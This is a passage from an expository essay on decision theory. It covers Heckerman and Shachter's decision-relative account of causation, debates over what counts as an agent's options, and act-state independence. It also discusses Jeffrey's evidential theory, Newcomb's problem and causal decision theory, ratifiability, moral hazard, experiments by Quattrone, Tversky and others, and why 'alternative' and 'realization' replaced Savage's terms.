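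In ruling out the four states, the doctor believes that her recommendation affects the cure only through whether the patient takes the drug. Heckerman and Shachter note that a 1995 paper by Angrist and others calls the same assumption the exclusion restriction. Her belief could be wrong. If her encouragement sped a patient's recovery by cheering him up, he might take the drug whether or not she recommended it, but be cured only if she did.

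They define this relation for any variables. X is *unresponsive to D in states limited by Y* if, for every possible state S and every pair of acts D₁ and D₂,

Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

The condition means that X can differ between two acts only if Y differs too. Here, D is the recommendation, Y is whether the patient takes the treatment and X is whether he is cured. For compliers and defiers, Y differs between the two recommendations, so the condition does not restrict the cure. For always takers and never takers, Y is the same under both recommendations, so the cure must be the same too. If Y contains no variables, the condition reduces to ordinary unresponsiveness.

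This condition is different from a statistical one that is easily confused with it. The statistical condition is that once we know whether the patient took the treatment, the physician's recommendation gives us no further information about his chance of being cured. Suppose half the patients are compliers who are never cured, and half are always takers who are cured. All of them satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's condition. If the physician recommends the treatment, everybody takes it, and the chance of a cure among those who take it is 1/2. If she advises against it, only the always takers take it, and the chance is 1. The chances differ because her advice changes which patients take the treatment, although it doesn't affect whether any patient is cured.

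In their 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter claimed that an earlier version of their condition implied the statistical one. Both 1995 papers deny this and suggest that a gene might affect how a person reacts to both advice and treatment.

### Causes relative to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter use this relation to define cause. A set of variables C causes a chance variable x, with respect to the decisions D, if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C, and no smaller subset of C meets this condition. Taking the treatment causes the cure with respect to the recommendation, because the recommendation can change whether some patients are cured, but only when it also changes whether they take the treatment.

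The recommendation itself also causes the cure. In any decision, a chance variable can't change unless the act changes, so the condition holds trivially when C contains the decision variable. The recommendation and the treatment are therefore both causes, each sufficient by itself. A set containing both would break the rule about smaller parts.

In the coin example, the bet causes winning even though it doesn't change the probability of winning. More strangely, the definition implies that winning and the variable "the coin matches her bet" cause each other. She wins exactly when the coin matches, so neither variable can change without the other. This no longer holds if there is even a slight chance that the person tossing the coin will cheat her out of a win. There is then a state in which she loses whichever way she bets, although one of her bets would match the coin. In that state, changing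 her bet changes whether the coin matches but not whether she wins, so winning no longer causes matching, though matching still causes winning.

Decision variables have no causes in this theory, because the person deciding picks their values. A variable that none of the decisions could change can't be a cause either. A patient's genes may affect both whether he follows advice and whether he recovers, but the physician's recommendation doesn't alter them, so they aren't causes of his cure with respect to that recommendation. They could be causes if the physician could also offer a therapy that changes genes.

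Whether one thing causes another can depend on which decisions are considered. Heckerman and Shachter consider whether a person's sex causes breast cancer. Someone might believe that changing the chromosomes by microsurgery at conception would change the risk of cancer, but that an operation at birth would not. For that person, sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to the microsurgery but not the operation. Heckerman and Shachter think the unqualified claim "gender is a cause of breast cancer" then makes no sense.

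Because of this relativity, people have to say which change they have in mind, and a decision-maker needn't work out the causes of things she can't alter. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter went further and claimed that "unless we can intervene, recognition of causality has no benefit". That is hard to accept, because a patient may want to know why she fell ill, and a court may have to decide whether a factory's smoke made her ill twenty years ago, even when nobody can do anything about the illness or the smoke. The 1995 papers allow for such questions, since the decisions need not be practicable and we can imagine one that would have altered the smoke.

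The definition doesn't explain cause in terms of something simpler, because the physician must already consider a causal question to fill in the table of states, namely what would happen to a patient under each recommendation. Heckerman and Shachter assume that people can answer such questions, and report that the decision-makers they have worked with are comfortable doing so. They concede in the 1994 paper that their definition is better for modeling actions than for explaining what causation is.

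It does offer a way to check whether an action has side effects. They call a decision a *direct intervention* on a variable if the decision can change that variable and affects the other chance variables only through it. Suppose the physician pays the patient to take the treatment. A small payment may be a direct intervention on whether the patient takes it. But the patient might spend a large payment on better health care, which could also help to cure him. Similarly, to test whether wealth makes a person happy, we might give somebody a large sum and tell him that it is stolen. This is a bad test if he minds where his money comes from, because the gift then affects his happiness directly as well as through his wealth.

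### When breaking an egg can fail

The cook might drop the egg or knock the bowl over, so he doesn't fully control whether the egg gets safely into the bowl, just as the physician doesn't fully control whether her patient takes the treatment. "Break into bowl" therefore describes something he may fail to do, and it is no longer obvious what he controls directly.

Ignoring this can lead to bad advice. With the utilities used earlier, the cook should use the bowl when his probability p of a good egg is above 7/8. Now suppose that whenever he breaks an egg into the bowl, there is one chance in ten that he knocks the bowl over and has no omelet. The expected utility of using the bowl falls from 10p to 9p. The expected utility of using the saucer is still 7 + 2p, which is higher for every p below 1 and equal when he is certain the egg is good.

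Savage's table can represent this cook if it includes states in which he would knock the bowl over, but "break into bowl" is then a loose label, because its row includes failures. It is harder to say exactly what the cook does in every state, whether or not his hand is steady. This is a question about what an agent's *options* are, which philosophers have studied much less than how to rank them. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, still describes work on the question as scarce.

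Jeffrey regarded an act as a proposition that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, objects with the example of Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek. She is in fact able to ford it, but the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can. Because fording the creek means getting across, the probability that she fails to get across, given that she fords it, is zero, so the danger gets no weight when the act is evaluated.

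Suppose getting across has a utility of 10, turning back 5 and being swept away −20, and Jane thinks she has a 60% chance of getting across if she decides to ford. If fording is an option, its expected utility is 10, and she ought to do it. If the option is deciding to ford, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and she ought to turn back, which is clearly the sensible answer.

Hedden sets three conditions on options. An option must be something a person can do, she must believe she can do it, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. The last condition excludes options that depend on abilities a person can't be sure of. Jane may have a double who is just as confident or doubtful as she is but isn't strong enough to ford the creek. It would be odd to advise the two women differently when neither could tell which of them she was.

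Hedden concludes that a person's options are the decisions she can make at that moment. Jane and her double can both decide to ford the creek, whatever happens after that. This conclusion affects Savage's practice of treating a whole policy as one act. Suppose you are invited to write a review. Accepting and then writing it would be best, but you expect that if you accept, you will never write it, which would be worse than declining. You should choose "accept, then write" if it is an option. On Hedden's view it isn't, because all you can do now is make a decision, and you believe that deciding to accept and write wouldn't get the review written. So you should decline. In Heckerman and Shachter's terms, whether you will later write the review is a chance variable when you reply to the invitation.

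### Can a decision fail too?

Treating the option as deciding to ford a creek, rather than fording it, helps only if decisions are less open to interference than actions. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues that they aren't. In his example, a man can invest his savings wisely, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will alter his brain if he is about to decide to jump. The man buys the tickets, so the angel never has to act. He could not have decided to jump, but this was because of the angel, not his beliefs or desires.

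Hedden answered that the demands of rationality don't apply to somebody in this position. Koon replies that the man was still foolish to buy lottery tickets when he could have invested the money, and that he would be far more foolish to choose the woodchipper if a spiteful imp had blocked only the investment. This seems right, because losing one option doesn't excuse a bad choice among the rest.

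Koon also has a more general argument. However healthy you are, someone in exactly your state of mind could be about to be killed by a bus. Deciding takes time, and she has none left, so she has no options. If people in the same state of mind must have the same options, then you have none either. Koon therefore gives up that requirement and keeps the requirement that people be able to do whatever counts as an option for them.

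Without the condition about matching states of mind, Koon sees no reason to restrict options to decisions. He proposes treating bodily and mental movements as options instead. An option specifies how a person will use every muscle and mental faculty under her control over the next short interval. Setting off for Damascus left foot first is a different option from setting off right foot first. Even ten muscles with ten settings each would allow ten billion combinations, and many of them would appear in the omelet table as "break into bowl".

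Movements can fail as well, and then Jane's problem returns. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines deciding whether to raise his arms while giving a small probability to being paralyzed. Suppose that probability is 1%, paralysis has a utility of −1,000, and the effort of raising his arms has a utility of −1. If he raises them, he isn't paralyzed, so this option has an expected utility of −1. If he keeps them down, paralysis is at least as likely as before, so the expected utility is −10 or worse. By this calculation, he ought to raise his arms all day long, merely because people who raise their arms aren't paralyzed. This absurd result counts against treating Koon's movements as options as much as against treating fording a creek as one.

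### Options that describe nothing

Schwarz agrees that options should be something like decisions, but he doubts that we can identify them by what the person decides to do. He uses Jeffrey's example of a marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "He decides to shoot at the target" is true of all of them. A description of the exact angles would distinguish them, but the marksman doesn't know the angles, so it would be unfair to call him irrational for missing a prize offered for one particular set.

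Jeffrey had proposed a different solution in the section "Probabilistic Acts; Trying" of *The Logic of Decision*. He treats an option as a set of probabilities for what the person may end up doing. Schwarz illustrates this with a robot that chooses to go left and then has a 0.8 probability of moving and a 0.2 probability of staying where it is.

Schwarz likes this but asks where the 0.8 comes from. Suppose the robot always moves when the way is clear, moves half the time when the floor is slippery, and never moves when there is a wall. If the probabilities of these conditions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it moves with probability 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.8. If it learns that the floor is probably slippery, and the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it moves with probability 0.1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. Its designers can't build in a fixed 0.8, because the robot has to work out new probabilities as it learns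 about its surroundings. It needs something other than "moving left" to attach these probabilities to, since it may fail to move.

Schwarz suggests giving the robot a label for each signal it can send to its motors. The label doesn't describe a movement or the signal. The robot learns from experience how likely it is to move left after choosing a given label, and in what conditions that fails. Schwarz thinks we should model people in the same way. Each decision a person can make has a label, which is what she chooses, and her beliefs connect the labels with what her body is likely to do.

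In Heckerman and Shachter's theory, a person picks the value of a decision variable, and anything that can turn out differently from what she intended is a chance variable. The values could be numbers, as long as she has beliefs about what each would lead to. We then learn very little about the world from knowing what she controls directly. She controls even the movement of her own arm only through her choice.

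Mullen's (2018) account is closer to Hedden's. Mullen holds that a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. This handles Jane's case, because she can be certain that she can decide to ford the creek but not that she can cross it. Schwarz would object that this requires too much certainty, since a person might doubt that she has the willpower to make a decision, or be unsure afterwards exactly what she decided.

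Schwarz expects a decision table with ordinary descriptions of the options to lead to the same choice as one with meaningless labels in most cases, because failure is usually unlikely or makes little difference. When failure does matter, as with the clumsy cook, we can describe the option as deciding or trying to break the egg into the bowl, and include what happens if he fails.

Schwarz's proposal leaves one kind of case unsolved. Suppose you suspect that a demon will strike you down if he sees that you are about to decide to turn left. That seems a good reason not to decide to turn left. But if he strikes, you never make the decision, so the probability that he strikes given that you decide to turn left is zero. The calculation therefore leaves out the danger, as it did for Jane at the creek. Schwarz concedes that decision theory may have to set such cases aside.

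## When the choice bears on the state

Nothing the cook does with the sixth egg can make it good or rotten. When a choice does affect which column of the table is the true one, the table can give terrible advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that if she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, studying is also wasted effort, so she shouldn't study. Suppose these are her utilities:

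| Act | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Skip | 10 | 2 |

Skipping is better by 2 units in both columns. If p is her probability of passing, the expected utility is 8p for studying and 8p + 2 for skipping, so she should skip whatever the value of p.

Savage's businessman used the same argument when he decided to buy the property because he would want it whichever party won the election. The argument works for him because buying a property has no effect on the election, but it fails for her because studying makes her more likely to pass. Suppose her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she skips. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, and skipping has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Passing adds 8 to her utility and studying subtracts 2, so she should study if it raises her chance of passing by more than 25 percentage points.

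Savage's theory therefore requires *act-state independence*, meaning that the choice of act makes no difference to which state obtains. Bradley (2014) explains in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* that without this condition we couldn't use the same probabilities for every act. Savage himself had doubts about the condition. In 1967 he asked whether it is good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being" (quoted in Spohn 1977, *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*).

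### Redrawing the columns

The cook who wasn't sure whether a rotten egg spoils an omelet could put that question into his states. The student can do the same with the question of what studying would achieve. Suppose she is certain that studying won't make her fail an exam she would otherwise have passed. That leaves three states:

| Act | Passes either way (0.3) | Passes only if she studies (0.6) | Fails either way (0.1) | Expected utility |
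|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Skip | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 |

The expected utilities are the same as before, but now each column has one probability for both rows. Skipping is no longer better in every state. Studying is better by 6 units in the middle column, which has probability 0.6, and skipping is better by 2 units in the other two columns, which have a combined probability of 0.4. Studying therefore has the higher expected utility, by 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.8. Her choice determines whether she passes if she is in the middle state, but it doesn't affect which state she is in.

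Spohn credits this way of building states to Peter Fishburn. He dislikes it because he thinks decision theorists should avoid claims about what would happen, and avoid assigning probabilities to them. He prefers another of Fishburn's models, which has no separate states and gives each act its own probabilities for the consequences. In that model, the student would need only the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3.

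A representation theorem is harder to prove when each act has its own probability measure. Spohn compares deriving one probability measure and a utility from preferences to pulling a rabbit out of a hat, and deriving a separate measure for every act to pulling out an elephant. He reports that Fishburn and a colleague managed the latter only with "a very big hat", by using probabilities supplied from outside the person's preferences. This doesn't bother Spohn much, because he thinks the notions of probability and utility can be meaningful without such a theorem.

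### Jeffrey's single set of propositions

Jeffrey wanted a theory that would work with the student's original two columns. As the philosopher Michael Titelbaum recounts in a textbook chapter, Jeffrey noticed that people often analyze decisions using states that depend on their acts, and he worried that they might be unable to find states that don't. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey replaced Savage's acts, states and consequences with propositions, such as "I study" and "I pass", each of which has a probability and a value.

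The value of an act A, with states S₁ to Sₙ, is

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × V(A and Sₙ).

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A. Savage's formula uses P(S) instead. The two formulas agree when the acts make no difference to the probabilities of the states. In the student's case the acts do make a difference, and Jeffrey's formula gives 7.2 for studying and 4.4 for skipping without any redrawing.

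Jeffrey's own example was nuclear deterrence. A country is deciding whether to arm, knowing that its rival will match its choice. In Titelbaum's version, war has a utility of −100 with nuclear weapons and −50 without, while peace has a utility of 0 with them and 50 without. Disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace. But somebody who believes in deterrence might think the chance of war is 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms. Arming then has a value of −10 and disarming −30. The dispute about disarmament is largely about those percentages, which play no part in the argument that disarming is better either way.

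Because her acts are propositions, the student can also ask how likely she is to study. Suppose she puts it at 0.8. Her probability of passing is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. She can also value passing itself by averaging 8 (passing after studying) and 10 (passing without studying), weighted by how likely each is if she passes. The result, about 8.15, measures how good the news that she will pass would be. The 0.8 affects this value but not the values of studying and skipping, which depend only on what is likely given each act.

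*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein posted on the Alignment Forum in February 2025, defends the version of Jeffrey's approach that the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped develop. They want a theory to be rich, covering every proposition a person can consider, including those about herself, and austere, leaving out whatever she thinks impossible. They argue that Savage's theory isn't rich because it assigns no probability to "I will study", and isn't austere because it requires the person to rank impossible acts. One commenter replied that Savage's theory can be made rich enough by broadening what counts as a state or an act.

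The post also separates a framework for describing beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing. Jeffrey's formula is not the only rule someone can use with his propositions. Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006) treats Savage's and Jeffrey's theories as parts of a single larger one. There, a Savage act is a conditional prospect such as "this consequence if the egg is good, that one if it is rotten". Savage's formula is for valuing such conditionals and Jeffrey's is for valuing plain propositions, so in Bradley's view they don't compete.

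### Newcomb's problem

They do seem to compete in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a person may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that one, and nothing if he predicted she would take both.

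| Act | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever she chooses, and let her utilities equal the dollar amounts. By Jeffrey's formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected utility for any accuracy above 50.05%. But the $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case she gets $1,000 more by taking both.

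In the exam, the act changes the probabilities of the columns because studying helps cause passing. Here the act changes the probabilities even though it has no effect on what is in the box. Act-state independence can therefore mean either causal or probabilistic independence. The prediction is causally independent of her choice but not probabilistically independent.

It is also possible to draw columns that have this the other way round:

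| Act | The predictor is right (0.99) | The predictor is wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor is equally likely to be right whichever act she chooses, so these columns are probabilistically independent of the act. Applied to them, Savage's formula favors taking one box, by $990,000 to $11,000. But whether the predictor is right depends causally on her choice. Once he has made his prediction, changing her mind would turn a right prediction into a wrong one, just as switching from heads to tails turned the bettor's win into a loss. If states must be causally independent of acts, only the first table is acceptable, and Savage's formula favors taking both boxes. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, considers this the correct answer and reports that examples of this kind convinced Jeffrey that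 his own formula doesn't always pick the right act.

The same problem can arise without a predictor. Suppose a smoker thinks that a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. She still gives cancer a probability of 20% if she continues and 5% if she quits, but only because continuing would be a sign that she has the gene. With the same utilities as before, Jeffrey's formula gives quitting the higher expected utility, even though she would be giving up something she enjoys and doing nothing to prevent cancer. Titelbaum quotes Skyrms's description of such a choice as "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms".

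### Causal decision theory

Philosophers who accept this diagnosis developed *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, not by what it indicates. They call the rule based on Jeffrey's formula *evidential decision theory*. The several versions of causal decision theory differ in how they incorporate the causal judgment.

Robert Stalnaker suggested one in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. They replace the probability of a state given the act in Jeffrey's formula with the probability that *if she did the act, the state would obtain*. For the student, the probability that she would pass if she studied is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, from the first two columns of her redrawn table. In Newcomb's problem, her choice has no effect on the prediction, so the probability that the million would be there if she took one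 box is the probability m that it is there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × m, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

Lewis's 1981 version uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies as fully as possible how the things a person cares about depend causally on what she does now. "She passes only if she studies" is a small example. To evaluate an act, Lewis averages its values under the hypotheses, weighting each value by the unconditional probability of its hypothesis, as Savage does with states and as the repaired exam table already does.

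Skyrms's version separates the factors the person can't influence from those she can. Suppose the exam is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the student is certain to pass if she studies and has an even chance if she skips studying. If it is hard, her chances are 0.8 and 0.1. Studying is worth 8 with an easy exam and 6.4 with a hard one, for an average of 7.2. Skipping is worth 6 and 2.8, for an average of 4.4. This method needs only her chance of passing a hard exam without studying, not a fact about whether she would have passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a reason to avoid Gibbard and Harper's conditionals. If there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, the probabilities of the conditionals for heads and tails don't add up to 1.

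Joyce's 1999 version starts with the possible worlds in which the person doesn't perform the act and moves the probability of each to nearby worlds in which she does. Which worlds count as nearby depends on what the act would cause. All these versions lead to the same choices when their background assumptions hold.

The name "causal decision theory" is slightly misleading. In 2023 Hedden proposed calling it counterfactual decision theory, because it favors acts that would have good outcomes if performed, whether or not the acts cause what is good about those outcomes. If the student is in the state where she passes either way, studying doesn't cause her to pass, but passing still counts toward the value of studying. J. Dimitri Gallow has replied that a new name is unnecessary.

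The most common objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. They can also agree that it would be rational to make yourself into a person who takes one box, if you could do so before the prediction, while holding that taking one box is irrational once the money is in place. This is consistent but awkward, because the rational person envies somebody for a choice she thinks foolish. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells agree that you should take both boxes but reject the usual reason for doing so. They give counterexamples to the principle that you should choose an act that is better whatever the causally independent facts are, and offer a different argument for taking both boxes.

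Ellery Eells tried to show that the evidential formula also favors taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor works from the person's beliefs and desires, which also produce her choice. If she knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further information about the prediction. Likewise, if the gene affects smoking only through a craving, then once the smoker has noticed her craving, lighting up is no further evidence that she has the gene. This argument, known as the tickle defense, depends on people knowing their own minds well. Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also work for people who don't.

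### Predicting your own choice

Jeffrey responded, in the second edition of his book, by requiring that a choice be *ratifiable*, meaning that it would still look best to somebody who knew she was going to make it. Skyrms makes this precise by updating the probabilities of the states on the assumption that the person has settled on an act. The act is ratifiable if no other act then has a higher expected utility by Savage's formula. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Somebody who has settled on one box is almost sure that the million is there and would do better to take both, while somebody who has settled on both has no reason to switch.

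Two of Skyrms's other examples are less tidy. A nice demon predicts her act perfectly and rewards her for matching the prediction:

| Act | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both acts are ratifiable. If she starts out 90% sure that the demon predicted act 1, Savage's formula gives 0.9 for act 1 and 0.2 for act 2, while Jeffrey's gives 1 and 2, so Savage's favors act 1 and Jeffrey's favors act 2. With a mean demon, she loses 50 if she chooses act 1 and he predicted it, 100 if she chooses act 2 and he predicted it, and nothing otherwise. Neither act is then ratifiable, because whichever she settles on, she will wish she had chosen the other.

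The nice demon is never wrong, so her probability for each prediction is also her probability for the matching act. By Savage's formula, act 1 is better if she is more than two-thirds sure she will choose it, and act 2 is better if she is less sure than that. What she ought to do therefore depends on what she expects herself to do, which is odd because she is still deciding.

Spohn thinks she should have no such expectation. He holds that a decision model must not contain probabilities for the acts that the person is choosing among. One of his reasons is that they would make no difference to her choice, because she chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Another is that bets can't reveal them. Suppose the student is offered a bet on her skipping. If it pays 3 units, skipping is now worth 7.4, so she takes the bet and skips, however much she would have lost on the bet by studying.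 If it pays 2, skipping is worth only 6.4, so she does neither. Her answer depends on whether the prize covers the gap of 2.8 between the two acts, not on how likely she thought she was to skip.

People do say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn reads this as a prediction about the circumstances. The speaker doubts that it will be warm, or that anyone will pay him to wear shorts. Once he has to decide whether to put them on, the remark is no longer appropriate.

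It follows that the student can't have a probability of passing either, except given one act or the other. If she said 0.78, we could work out that she gives herself a probability of (0.78 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.8 of studying. Savage's theory avoids this because its states don't depend on the act. But the same calculation applies to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, somebody who thinks it 50% likely that the million is in the box must also think it 50% likely that she will take one box. So a causal decision theorist who gives the prediction a probability is also predicting her own act. This doesn't affect her choice in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the probability is, but with the nice demon her choice depends on that probability.

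Isaac Levi took a similar view, that deliberation crowds out prediction, and concluded that Newcomb's problem rests on probabilities that nobody deliberating should have. Joyce replied that causal decision theory doesn't need probabilities for acts, but that a person may have them. Betting is a bad way to measure them because the bet can change the act, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures. This is a good answer to Spohn's argument about bets, since a quantity may exist even if one instrument disturbs it. Joyce adds that a person who regards herself as free needn't base her beliefs about her acts on her past record, because her decision is new evidence of what she will do. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, also argues that such probabilities are possible. He thinks this is a problem for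 attempts to derive a person's degrees of belief from theorems like Savage's, which leave out probabilities for acts.

Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no role in choosing is harder to answer. In the exam example, neither formula uses them to compare studying with skipping. Where they do make a difference, as in the nice demon case, they give her a reason to choose act 1 only because she already expects to choose it.

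### Influence that an observer can't see

Economists have mostly approached act-state independence through a different problem. They want to infer a person's beliefs from her bets, but she may be able to influence what she is betting on. Insurers call this moral hazard. For example, a homeowner with generous fire insurance may be careless with matches. Drèze, in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, describes such a person as choosing both an "act" in Savage's sense and an unobserved "strategy" that may influence events. For each act, she picks the strategy that maximizes its expected utility.

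Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a manager who can recommend for or against promoting a colleague's employee, and so can make the probability of promotion anything from 1/4 to 3/4. Suppose she cares only about money and values each dollar equally. A bet that pays $100 if the employee is promoted is worth $75 to her, because she would recommend him. A bet that pays $100 if he isn't promoted is also worth $75, because she would advise against him. Someone who saw only her bets and trusted Savage's theory would conclude that promotion and non-promotion each had a probability of 3/4.

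Drèze allowed for this by weakening an assumption about timing. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two bets she gets. Ordinarily it makes no difference whether the coin is tossed before or after the promotion is decided. But here she wins with probability 3/4 if she sees the coin first, because she can steer the decision her way, and with probability 1/2 if she sees it afterwards, whatever she said. Drèze therefore assumed only that she never strictly prefers the later toss.

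The manager herself could redefine the states. Each act would pair a bet with a recommendation, and each state would specify how her colleague would respond to each recommendation. This doesn't help an observer who can't see what she recommends. Baccelli shows that Savage's framework can still describe her bets as functions from states to payoffs if we drop some of Savage's postulates. He therefore disputes the common view that the framework is useless whenever people can influence events. He grants that the view may be right about advice, as opposed to description, and the student's first table supports the view in that case.

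In Aumann's example, a husband values money less if his wife dies, so his bets are a poor guide to his beliefs. Drèze and Edi Karni argued that we could still separate beliefs from utilities in cases of moral hazard, where people can influence the events they bet on. Unlike Drèze, Karni lets the observer see the actions people take to influence those events. Baccelli argues that moral hazard isn't enough in general. He makes a related point in his 2021 paper, which shows that even when a person's preferences fit expected utility, as Savage's theory requires, they don't determine whether her probabilities vary with her acts. An observer therefore has to assume act-state independence.

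### Choosing the signs of good luck

*Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reported two experiments designed to test whether people act on what their choices cause or on what their choices reveal. In one, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercising. Some learned that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others learned that such people tolerate it less well. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had learned was a sign of a long life. Keeping an arm in cold water for longer doesn't lengthen anybody's life, so they were in the position of the smoker who quits because of her genes.

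In the other experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about what sort of voters determine the margin of victory in an election. A single vote had the same effect under both, but only one let students imagine that by voting they could induce other like-minded people to vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, though the experiment didn't measure actual turnout.

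Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Players cooperated in 3% of choices when they knew their opponent had competed, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Many players would therefore compete in either case but cooperate when they didn't know what the opponent had done, contrary to the sure-thing principle. In a version of Newcomb's problem, 65% of participants took only one box.

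Shafir and Tversky thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. They also discussed what they called quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without really believing they can. But the same pattern would make sense for someone who follows Jeffrey's formula and thinks her opponent reasons as she does. While she doesn't know what he has done, her own cooperation is evidence that he has cooperated too. Once she knows, her own choice gives her no further evidence about his, so she competes. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

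Later experiments examined when people fool themselves in this way. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggested that a person who produces a favorable sign on purpose can take comfort in it only by treating her own action as something she merely observed. They expected this to happen only when the situation is imprecise enough to leave her some leeway. They tested the idea in four experiments in which people tracked dots, and concluded that self-deception requires vagueness. The cold-water case fits this account, since nobody can say exactly when pain becomes unbearable.

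## Why acts became alternatives and consequences became realizations

Heckerman and Shachter did not dispute Savage's basic ideas, but they replaced two of his terms in a footnote to their 1995 conference paper. They used "alternative" instead of "act" because it is "more commonly used today". They used "realization" instead of "consequence" because "consequence" suggests something we ought to care about, and analysts often want to model things they don't directly care about. They said they did not intend to change the meaning of either term.

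They quote Savage's omelet story with the new words substituted in square brackets, so that each of the cook's alternatives "will have some [realization] of concern to you". This reads oddly, because they chose "realization" to avoid suggesting concern. Savage's wording also weakens their reason for the change, since he would not have needed to add "of concern to you" if "consequence" already implied that the cook cared.

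### How "alternative" took over

In the 1950s, "alternative" could mean what Savage called a consequence. In their 1957 textbook, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote of actions that lead to outcomes, and noted that people also called an outcome a "prospect", a "stimulus" or an "alternative". Hansson (1994) quotes the passage in *Decision Theory: A Brief Introduction*, but he uses "alternative" to mean a course of action, as nearly everybody does now.

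Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer still used the term "acts" in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Decision analysis separated from statistical decision theory later that decade. According to Raiffa's memoir *Decision Analysis*, Ronald Howard published the first paper to mention the new field in 1966, and Raiffa's textbook followed in 1968. Raiffa used "alternatives" in the title of a 1969 report for the RAND Corporation, *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*.

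Howard gave alternatives a central place. *The Clarity Test*, a tribute to him by the consulting firm SDG, describes his view that every decision rests on a three-legged stool of what we want (values), what we can do (alternatives) and what we know (information). In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) turn the legs into questions for the analyst to ask.

Howard's list of alternatives, information and values differs from Savage's acts, states and consequences. Alternatives match acts, and values match utilities. Information covers the states, their probabilities and what each alternative would lead to. Consequences are not a separate item in Howard's list, because the analyst gets what would happen from the information and how good it would be from the values.

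Analysts also treat alternatives as things that somebody has to think of. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney (2021) frames a decision in three steps: defining it, identifying the objectives and creating an appealing set of alternatives. In Savage's formal model, nobody has to create the acts, because the set of acts already contains every function from states to consequences. Keeney still writes of the "consequences" of each alternative. Heckerman and Shachter changed both words, but only "alternative" was already in common use.

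### What "alternative" suggests

We normally call something an act only if somebody does it. The cook will do only one of the three things in the omelet table, so two of his "acts" will never take place. "Alternative" fits all three. It also distinguishes the available choices from the commitment to one of them. Tom Spradlin's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, a glossary from the Decision Analysis Society, compares a decision to signing a check and handing it over. Until then, the person has only a choice between two or more alternatives.

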